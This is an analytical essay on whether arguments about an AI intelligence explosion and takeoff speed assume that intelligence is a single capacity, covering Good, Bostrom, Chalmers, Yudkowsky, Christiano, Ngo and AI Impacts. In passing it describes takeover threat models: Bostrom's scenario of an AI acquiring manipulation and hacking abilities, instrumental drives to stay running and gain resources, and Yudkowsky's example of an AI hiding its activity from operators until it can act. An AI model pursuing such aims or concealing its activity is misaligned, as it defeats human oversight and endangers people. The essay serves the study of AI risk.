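# The unity of intelligence in arguments about AI takeoff, self-improvement and instrumental convergence

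## Bostrom's argument and the assumption of one general capacity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, and machine ability rises far above the human level. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a book-length argument on it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both wrote of intelligence as something a machine can have more or less of. But a person can be excellent at algebra and bad at judging other people's moods, and the abilities of AI systems are often even more uneven. Where do arguments about an explosion and its dangers depend on intelligence being one capacity, and do they still hold if it is many skills that improve at different rates?

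Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from whether intelligence is a single general ability, because a general ability could improve gradually over thirty years and an isolated skill could improve greatly in a month.

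Bostrom also makes two claims about the goals a very capable system would have. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant agent could have a trivial or terrible one. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

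A general capacity is a single ability said to underlie performance across most intellectual tasks. People who speak of one can mean three different things:

- One mechanism: the same process or algorithm does the work in every domain. The company DeepMind used one learning procedure, AlphaZero, to produce strong play at chess, Go and shogi.
- One scale: abilities rise together closely enough for one number to summarise them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called g.
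- Transfer to new domains: ability gained in some domains carries over to domains the system was not built or trained for. A system trained only to write software would show it by also spotting flaws in contracts.

One of these can be present without another. AlphaZero used one mechanism for every game but had no transfer, since it trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go. A school might find that its pupils fit one scale because rested and well-taught children do better in every subject, even though no single process produces their performance in all of them.

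### Good's step from every activity to machine design

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design them better than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

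The step to machine design follows logically from the definition, which covers every intellectual activity. The definition doesn't require these activities to depend on a common mechanism or be measurable on a common scale. A machine running ten thousand unrelated expert programs would qualify, provided each program beat every human at its own activity and one of them designed machines.

The definition does not guarantee a second round of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good's account implicitly assumes that the process of designing a better machine can be iterated. If the first ultraintelligent machine built a successor that was better at physics but no better at designing machines, the series would stall after one step. For the series to continue, each machine has to pass on an improved ability to design, and Good gave no separate argument that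 it would.

Good does assume a single scale of ability in a remark about cost. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That is plausible only if extra hardware raises all the machine's abilities together. He also leaned towards a single mechanism, expecting the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reinforcement and took instruction much as a child does. His deduction does not depend on this guess about engineering.

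Good could also have started from a weaker assumption, since a machine that surpassed people only at machine design could still begin a chain of better designers. He would then have needed a further argument that the machines would also surpass people at the other intellectual activities.

### Superintelligence as a level

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is good only at chess. He allows for narrower cases, such as an "engineering superintelligence", but says he will specify when he means one. Read strictly, the definition requires breadth but does not specify where it comes from, so the cabinet of expert programs would qualify here as well. Bostrom then says that "superintelligence" refers by default to systems with a superhuman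 *level* of general intelligence, and the word "level" shifts the definition from breadth across domains to a position on a single scale.

Bostrom's diagram of takeoff also represents capability as a single quantity. It plots the capability of the most advanced system against time, and the curve crosses first a human baseline and then a line for the combined ability of all humanity. A system with uneven skills would not cross the human baseline at a single moment. It might pass the human level in programming ten years before it did so in running a business, so takeoff would have no clear start. Another figure, based on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on one line, with the two humans very close together.

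Bostrom knows that a single measure of intelligence can mislead. He imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and says we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions. He thinks the brain may run on a very small number of fundamental mechanisms. But he also notes that people with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes yet are normal in most other respects, and infers that human talents need specialised circuitry as well as general processing power.

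### The rate equation

To estimate the speed of a takeoff, Bostrom writes the rate of change in intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O (optimisation power) is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and R (recalcitrance) is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms. It still puts intelligence on one scale, since I can have a rate of change only if it is a quantity.

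Effort can come from the system, the project's staff and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system's contribution overtakes the other two. After the crossover, every gain in I adds to O, which in turn raises I. The simplest way to write this feedback is O = cI, where c is a constant that converts intelligence into research effort and I starts at 1.

If R is constant and c/R is 0.5 per year, then dI/dt = 0.5I. The solution is e^(0.5t), which reaches about 2.7 after two years. If instead the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, so that R = k/I, and c/k is 0.5 per year, then dI/dt = 0.5I². The solution is now 1/(1 − 0.5t), which becomes infinite at two years. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI, the two effects cancel and I grows linearly.

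| Recalcitrance | Solution | I after 1 year | I after 18 months | I after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | e^(0.5t) | 1.65 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Falling, R = k/I | 1/(1 − 0.5t) | 2 | 4 | diverges |
| Rising, R = kI | 1 + 0.5t | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

Bostrom's illustration combines outside effort with the system's own. Before the crossover, constant outside effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, while recalcitrance falls as capacity grows. After the crossover, capacity grows at the rate dI/dt = (E + I)I, where I is the system's capacity and E is the outside effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and the formula goes to infinity at 18 months. Bostrom adds that physical limits would stop the real process sooner.

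So the forecast depends heavily on R. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind this kind of forecast lack support, and that Bostrom's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. His objection would apply even if intelligence were perfectly unified. Someone could also accept Bostrom's view of R but deny that I is one quantity.

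### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level, and they differ in how much unity of intelligence they assume. The argument from hardware assumes the least. A project with one human-level program can buy more computers to run more copies of it or run it faster. This multiplies what the program can already do, but any gap in its abilities remains in every copy.

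Gains from content require a stronger assumption. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed. Within weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent. For this to happen, skill at reading has to transfer to new domains, producing competence in chemistry, law and every other subject the library covers.

Bostrom illustrates one mechanism for a sudden jump by imagining an AI with two subsystems, one holding problem-solving techniques for particular domains and the other a general-purpose reasoner. While the reasoner is weak, its solutions are always worse than the specialised ones, so programmers can improve it steadily without improving the system's overall performance. Once its solutions start to be better than the specialised ones, the whole system improves at the reasoner's pace with no increase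 in effort. To an outside observer, the system's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, appears to fall sharply at that point.

Suppose the reasoner starts at 10 points and gains 10 a month in every domain. If the specialised techniques score 50 everywhere, overall performance is flat for four months and then climbs in every domain at once. If they instead score 20 in one domain, 50 in a second and 90 in a third, the reasoner catches up with them after one, four and eight months, and the single sharp bend becomes three smaller ones. The takeoff is then more gradual, even though there is still only one mechanism. An abrupt takeoff also requires the reasoner to catch up with the specialised techniques at about the same time in most domains. Bostrom presents the abrupt case only as a possibility.

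### Replacing one number with a list of skills

Suppose we replace the single quantity I with a list of separate skills, such as writing code, designing experiments, persuading people, diagnosing illness and planning a military campaign. Each skill has its own level and its own recalcitrance, so each needs its own version of the equation. O now depends only on the skills used in AI research, so a system that becomes twice as persuasive does not thereby become any better at designing its successor.

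A model with two skills shows the effect. Let A be skill at AI research and P skill at persuasion, both starting at 1, with research effort cA going into each. Let c/R be 0.5 a year for A and 0.05 for P, so that persuasion is ten times harder to improve. If recalcitrance is constant for both, after two years A reaches 2.7 and P about 1.17. If A's recalcitrance instead falls as in the divergent case above, while P's stays constant, A passes 1,000 less than a day before the two-year mark, when P is only about 1.7. Removing persuasion from the model would not change A's growth.

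AI research requires several skills, and weakness in one can limit the progress made with the others. For example, progress might depend on both writing code and choosing which experiments to run, with the weaker skill determining the rate. If coding improves while choice of experiments stays at 1, optimization power O stays at c, and coding ability grows linearly instead of exponentially.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same kind of replacement in an economic model. Standard models use one number to summarise how research produces ideas. He considers this implausible for AI research and instead models a set of research tasks. He separates capability, the share of those tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over. Gains in efficiency alone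 eventually stall, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do become the bottleneck. A self-sustaining explosion therefore requires gains in capability as well as efficiency.

### From research skill to the other superpowers

Bostrom does not assume that a system starts out good at everything. He describes an explosion that begins with a machine "perhaps sub-human in most respects", but with a talent for coding and AI research. And when he asks what a superintelligence could do, he sets IQ-like measures aside and lists six "cognitive superpowers", each a task at which a system might excel:

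- intelligence amplification, or improving its own intelligence
- strategising
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers. Bostrom thinks an engineering AI could conceivably have only the technology superpower, though he suspects that real engineering would draw on wider abilities, such as understanding what users want and coping with unexpected faults.

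Bostrom argues that a system with enough skill at intelligence amplification has every other intellectual ability within its "indirect reach", meaning that it can build the modules and skills it lacks, including empathy and political acumen. In his takeover scenario, the AI gains this superpower first and uses it to develop the other five. Skill at AI research can therefore transfer indirectly to a domain like persuasion, even if the two skills are not alike, as long as the AI can use its research skill to build the ability to persuade.

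Indirect reach is a better answer to uneven skills than an appeal to one scale, but it leaves the timing open. By Bostrom's own account, present-day humans have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, provided we can eventually build one, which might take centuries. In the two-skill model, the timing depends on the recalcitrance of P. It could be low if persuasion can be learned from existing text. It would be much higher if the system had to try its arguments on thousands of people and wait to see what they did, because no amount of skill at AI design would remove the wait.

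### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had already given a version of the argument that treats intelligence as a single property, and then looked for one that doesn't. In the first version, human-level AI will arrive and soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which will soon lead to AI far beyond us. Chalmers acknowledges that this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. It also depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead started at 10% and halved with each generation, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

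Chalmers then grants that the critics may be right. There may be many ways to evaluate a mind, none of which deserves the name "intelligence", or the correlations behind g may hold among humans but not machines. He therefore replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is a capacity we care about that is correlated with G. His example of G is programming ability, and his example of H is some specific reasoning ability.

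The proof starts from the assumption that we can create a system whose G is δ times ours, with δ greater than 1. Because the ability to create G rises at least in proportion to G, that system can create another whose G is at least δ times its own, and after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. H only has to follow G loosely, in that for any level of H there must be some level of G beyond which every system has at least that much H. If a hundredfold rise in H needs a thousandfold rise in G, that takes 73 generations instead of 49.

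This argument requires much less than a single general intelligence. G and H can depend on entirely different mechanisms, and no single number has to summarise all of a system's abilities. Each H that matters only has to be correlated with G. If a capacity isn't, the conclusion doesn't cover it but still holds for the others. Chalmers weakens the requirement further by allowing the correlation to hold only within some class of systems that we could build. He also allows G to be correlated with the ability to *create* systems that have H, even if it isn't correlated with H itself, which is close to what Bostrom later called indirect reach.

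The remaining risk is a "correlation obstacle", in which programming ability explodes but the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace does not. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations a substantive open question. He suspects that enough of them hold to make any explosion an interesting one, and he thinks a lack of motivation, or a decision to prevent the explosion, is more likely to stop it. But loose correlation is a very weak condition. The divergent two-skill model satisfies it because persuasion eventually passes any given level, yet persuasion does not double until research skill has grown about 22,000-fold. If physical limits halt research skill before then, G will have exploded without an explosion in H.

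## Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether general ability arrives suddenly

Chalmers left open how strongly skill at AI research correlates with other abilities. Human evolution is one case in which many abilities arrived close together. Within a few million years of splitting from the ancestors of chimpanzees, humans had developed metallurgy, medicine and spaceflight, while chimpanzees had developed none of them. Yudkowsky thinks AI could make a similar jump. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects AI to far surpass humans, but he thinks weaker systems will transform the world first.

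### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. "Cross-domain" means that the ability works in many fields, so the definition makes transfer to new domains part of intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

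Yudkowsky first supports the claim that a modest change can produce such transfer by comparing human and chimpanzee brains, which share nearly all their large structures. He and Nate Soares describe the human brain as three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's and slightly upgraded, with no extra module for engineering, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

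Natural selection also had little time to build such a module. A gene that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Unrelated genes can spread at the same time, but a gene that works only in combination with another cannot spread until the other is common. If 300,000 generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, only about 340 such genes could have spread one after another.

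Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for skill at nuclear physics or metallurgy, yet humans can do both. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Yudkowsky infers that the abilities selection did reward, such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, depended on something general enough to cover these fields too. He argues that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain brought ability in many domains at once, so designs that generalise this widely must exist, and AI developers might find one.

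This is good evidence that wide transfer is possible. Wide transfer doesn't require abilities to fit one scale, since a system could gain ability in many domains at once and then improve in them at different rates. The evidence also doesn't establish that developers will find such a design before narrower systems have changed the economy.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that the change was not small, because selection on brains might have become a thousand times stronger once early humans competed mainly by thinking. He replies that human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and that stronger selection would imply a larger mental gap between the species. This reply protects his main claim in 2013, that selection on intelligence showed no sign of diminishing returns. But it weakens the claim he relies on in 2021, that a small change had a huge effect.

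He also draws on the growth of hominid brains. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection favours more of it only when its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. In a summary of the 2013 report, Yudkowsky reads the growth as a sign that extra tissue became more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring improved. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution covered the second stretch much faster than the first. This inference assumes that AI development passes through similar stages, which isn't true of a system that writes good code before it can walk across a room.

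### Christiano's case for gradual progress

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion to the 2018 essay, Christiano proposes an economic test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the essay's 3% baseline, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

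Christiano's basic argument has two premises. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so when many people are trying to build it, someone produces the worse version first. And a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power as the best one. If investors would pay some sum for an AI that could take over the world, others could have paid half as much six months earlier for an AI that could transform it but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He thinks this pattern has held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

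Christiano regards the chimpanzee case as the best argument against his view, but thinks it has a different explanation. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. It also can't look ahead, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from shared knowledge than groups do. Traits tend to change smoothly under selection but can change abruptly without it. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

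Christiano applies the same reasoning to universality, the ability to keep learning up to arbitrarily high levels, given enough time. One argument for a fast takeoff is that an AI will suddenly become much more powerful when it becomes universal. Christiano replies that if universality is very helpful, designers will give up speed or money to get it as early as possible. The first universal systems will then be weak and improve from there.

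Christiano's argument doesn't require intelligence to consist of many separate skills. A single program whose ability in every field rose by a fifth each year would fit it, as long as people could put each year's version to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson on the gradualist side. Hanson expected intelligence to have many parts, but a commenter in the online discussion of the essay, apparently Christiano, dismisses Hanson's claims about "lots of parts" as irrelevant to the gradualist conclusion and says he disagrees with many of them.

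### Precursors with little impact

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse systems will come first, but denies that they must have nearly as much impact. A system built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability, and one with 95% of the ability need not have 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they have not built a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also asks which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

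An AI's environment can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. A slight gain in its ability to hide its activity would then produce a large change in behaviour, even if all its abilities had improved smoothly.

Regulation is another such threshold. Yudkowsky thinks designing vaccines faster no longer helps much, because most of the delay comes from approval. He therefore expects economic growth to stay at around 5% until an AI system can bypass human institutions altogether. Christiano answers that there is plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and that it is unlikely every jurisdiction would refuse to build them.

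Yudkowsky grants that the first universal AI may well be weaker than a human. But its developers could then give it a hundred times more computing power, and nothing in Christiano's argument implies that the next stage would take years. The AI might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic and mastering Go within a day. On this point, uneven skills support the case for a fast takeoff, because a system that had just become general would already be far above human level at several tasks.

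Christiano replies that competition makes sudden leaps less likely. A large laboratory can leap ahead in a field where an individual programmer holds the record, which is how he explains DeepMind's sudden success at Go. He does not expect such leaps after an industry has invested trillions of dollars, because its leading projects will already have made the easy improvements. He says his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day start doing so.

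They also disagree about measurement. When Christiano proposes comparing AI's rate of progress from one year to the next, Yudkowsky asks, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggests the computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of output for a fixed budget, but concedes that it may be hard to combine tasks into a measure that matters. Their arguments therefore depend on different kinds of unity. Yudkowsky's requires a mechanism that transfers widely, but not a common scale of progress. Christiano's requires a measure of usefulness coherent enough to rise smoothly, whatever the mechanism.

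Both views were hard to test in advance. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming very significantly before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He would also be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later without being fully general. Gradual improvement in coding tools therefore supports Christiano's forecast but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because his firmer predictions are about what happens after a system becomes general.

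### Whether developers repeat evolution's oversights

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee case. The explanation holds only if there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers continually pursue simple changes of comparable power. Ngo is about 50% confident in the first claim and about 30% confident in the second, but stresses that these numbers are rough.

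He doubts the first claim because culture may not have been very useful to animals without other skills. Suppose each learner copies a technique correctly with probability p and passes it on. The expected length of the chain is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 90%, 20 when p is 95% and 100 when p is 99%. A steady improvement in memory or attention could then produce a sharp rise in accumulated knowledge, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. If so, the human jump did not happen merely because evolution had been selecting for other things.

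On the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers also miss simple ideas. The field of AI largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing an early form of them. An idea discovered late may also have a larger effect. If a new method works better the more computing power it has, discovering it after computing has been getting cheaper for ten years produces a bigger jump than discovering it at the start.

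Ngo's other objection is to Christiano's contrast with evolution. Developers want useful systems, but a training process optimises whatever they can measure. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned by predicting text, and its developers hoped that other skills would follow. Such training resembles natural selection more than Christiano's argument suggests, because the abilities people care about are partly side effects and could appear abruptly. Christiano accepts that this often happens within a single training run, but denies that it happens across the whole field, where many teams compare results and abandon methods that don't help.

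Ngo also gives a reason why usefulness might rise smoothly even when researchers miss important ideas. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive by itself, whereas people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot. An AI that drafts good contracts but misjudges clients is still useful to a lawyer who handles the clients. This argument favours Christiano and is strongest when the AI's skills are uneven.

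### What a chain reaction shows about self-improvement

Christiano gives the argument from recursive self-improvement the same answer as the others, that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies with an example from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can cause a fission that releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one.

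If k is 0.999, one neutron leads to a total of 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, each generation is slightly larger than the last, and the reaction keeps growing. After 10,000 generations, each new generation is about 22,000 times the size of the first. Being "slightly worse" at self-improvement could similarly lead to much worse results.

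But the divergence takes many generations, and after a thousand the totals are about 630 and 1,700 neutrons. How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. At k = 1.001 the reaction takes about 693 generations to double. If each round of AI improvement took an hour, doubling would take 29 days, and if each took a month, it would take 58 years.

The physicist Enrico Fermi's first self-sustaining pile, in Chicago in 1942, illustrates this. Yudkowsky recounts that, at a k of 1.0006, its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky uses the pile only as a simple process to consider before a more complicated one, and says he is not arguing by analogy.

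The pile's activity also rose visibly before the threshold. Each time Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out another step, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. A pile with a steady outside supply of neutrons settles at 1/(1 − k) times that supply, which is twice the supply at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. If human researchers are the outside supply and AI's contribution sets k, then at k = 0.5 humans and AI together achieve twice as much as humans alone. Christiano expects to see this stage first, with people and AI together twice as good at AI research as people alone.

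So a feedback process can have a sharp threshold and still approach it slowly. If k rose by 0.1 a year, it would take five years to go from 0.5 to 1. If a single discovery raised it from 0.3 to 1.2, there would be no intermediate stage. Christiano expects the slower rise because many well-funded groups will be working on the problem. Yudkowsky considers a leap plausible because he thinks a single discovery may be enough to produce a widely general design. The mathematics of chain reactions can't settle which of them is right, because k is an input to it.

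Christiano's version is still fast. He suggests that after AI first doubles the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, the whole series would fit within a year. He argues that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and "that would have been the one to foom". Yudkowsky thinks the mediocre stage might last a month, or even an hour. Neither estimate covers skills outside AI research, because k measures only the return on research effort.

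### Simple cores and missing pieces

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, defends the sudden view in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple, undiscovered core, and treats the human cortex as evidence for it, since people use the same learning machinery for language, physics and running companies. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, not from large language models, and expects this new kind to go from unimpressive to superintelligent with little further research. This would undermine Christiano's second premise, because slightly worse versions of the new AI would have little practical value while language models did the useful work. Byrnes's case is weaker if language models keep acquiring abilities that he thinks require the new design, or if they speed up the search for it so much that the world has already changed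 when someone finds it.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave more possibilities open in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They accept that progress can look incremental, and cite the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing roughly exponentially. They still think AI will probably cross a critical threshold, though they don't know where it lies. AI might cross it with a larger model, with a new architecture, or when AI systems become able to build smarter ones.

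A sudden jump might also come from the last of several abilities becoming good enough. Suppose a research project needs five separate skills and fails if any one is missing. An AI has a 95% chance of managing each of the first four, but only a 10% chance of managing the fifth, long-term memory, so it completes about 8% of projects. If better memory raises that 10% to 90%, it completes about 73%. This jump doesn't depend on a simple core or a common scale, so someone can defend sudden takeoff without assuming a single general ability.

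Yudkowsky and Soares also say their case for catastrophe does not depend on the speed of takeoff. They think very rapid self-improvement is "decently likely", but their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. They think the possibility of a threshold mainly affects how early people need to respond. If people wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, they may have very little time left.

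## How separate skills affect discontinuities and automated AI research

Robin Hanson doubted that any single advance could make an AI suddenly better at everything. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that a capable mind consists of many parts and a huge store of accumulated content, such as facts, habits and methods for particular kinds of problem. If a system's ability is the average of a thousand equal parts, an insight that doubles one of them raises the average by 0.1%. Hanson thought that better overall design helps but that most of the work is acquiring content, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984.

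Even if intelligence has a thousand parts, progress may not be gradual, because a single project with enough computing power could improve them all in a month. Hanson's argument for gradual progress also relied on his expectation that many firms would develop different parts and trade them, so that no project could get far ahead of the others.

Large language models only partly fit his picture. They contain an enormous amount of content, but they acquire it through one learning procedure, mostly from text that people had already written. A training run absorbs in months what people took centuries to accumulate. Content that nobody has written down, such as the knack of running a particular factory, still has to be accumulated slowly.

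### Jumps measured in years of past progress

Historical data can show how often one advance abruptly raises a technology's performance. Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, announced that she was collecting reasons to expect such a jump near the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Her research group published the collection as AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and expresses its size in years:

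size = improvement from the advance / average yearly improvement before it

In 2007, for example, the record on a long-running rating list for chess programs jumped by slightly more than it would have risen in five years at the earlier rate.

Whether a development counts as a discontinuity depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts also excludes metrics that start from zero, since the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters.

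In 2018 AI Impacts saw no convincing reason to put the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. But its historical study was unfinished, and *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* dates the work to at least 2015–2019. By 2020 the researchers had examined 37 trends and found ten events that each advanced some metric by more than 100 years' worth of progress, along with 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps.

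Large discontinuities are therefore less rare than the 2018 wording suggests. However, the researchers looked for trends in which they suspected a jump, and some of the trends cover centuries, so the chance that a given technology will jump in a given year still looks low.

### The one-algorithm and uneven-skills arguments

AI Impacts considers two arguments for a jump in AI progress that make opposite assumptions about intelligence. The "one algorithm" argument assumes that intelligence has a single mechanism. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers may discover it in a few steps, perhaps one, and each step would bring enormous progress because intelligence is so valuable. One reason to think it is simple is that human intelligence evolved quickly. Another is the suspicion that a large class of intellectual work requires little more than the mental moves needed for Go.

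This argument implies a jump only if nobody has found the algorithm yet. If deep learning is already the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which people would ordinarily expect to bring continuous progress.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and large discontinuities are still rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause discontinuities that its historical search had missed. This reply depends on other inventions being a fair comparison. Someone who thinks intelligence has a simple core can reasonably deny that they are, because no earlier invention could do intellectual work in so many fields.

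The "uneven skills" argument assumes that abilities are separate. To replace a person at a job, a machine must reach some minimum level in every skill the job requires. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, its strongest will be far above the human level. Self-driving cars, for instance, might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are otherwise safe enough to be allowed on the road. Bicycle safety would then improve suddenly when the cars became common, even if every component had improved steadily.

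AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strong skills before its weak ones are ready, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But some strengths are hard to use this way, since a computer's fast reactions are of little use to a driver who is still steering. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if it found that it had overlooked a pattern of such jumps, or if there were special reasons to expect a jump from AGI that people could not reduce by working with the machines.

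Uneven skills can also make the change more gradual when AI goes from slightly worse than humans to slightly better. Some people expect a sudden jump at that point, but AI Impacts replies that people differ in ability and that the gap between person and machine varies by task, so the machine overtakes different people at different tasks at different times.

### Jumps and accelerations in 2026

Progress in 2026 was very fast, but its most visible record was not a large discontinuity on this measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, described in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had scored 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equalled 5/14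 of a year of progress, or a little over four months. This is an upper limit on the discontinuity, because some of the five points would have been expected from the trend anyway.

Leading models also now stay ahead of their rivals for less time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, stayed at the top of the index for about a year, and that no later model had led for much more than three months. This fits Christiano's expectation that competition leaves little room for one project to leap ahead. But measuring jumps in years of past progress makes them look small when past progress was fast. A 28-point gain in one step would equal two years of progress at the recent rate, far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

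Pretraining loss shows a different pattern. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to solve problems or follow instructions, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's measurements of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

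That is a change in slope, which can happen without a jump. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.117, as much as five years at the old rate. This would be a discontinuity about the size of the chess example if a single model had achieved it, but an acceleration if a series of models had each contributed a little.

The cause is also disputed. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, much of the steep fall comes from catching up, and the fall should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

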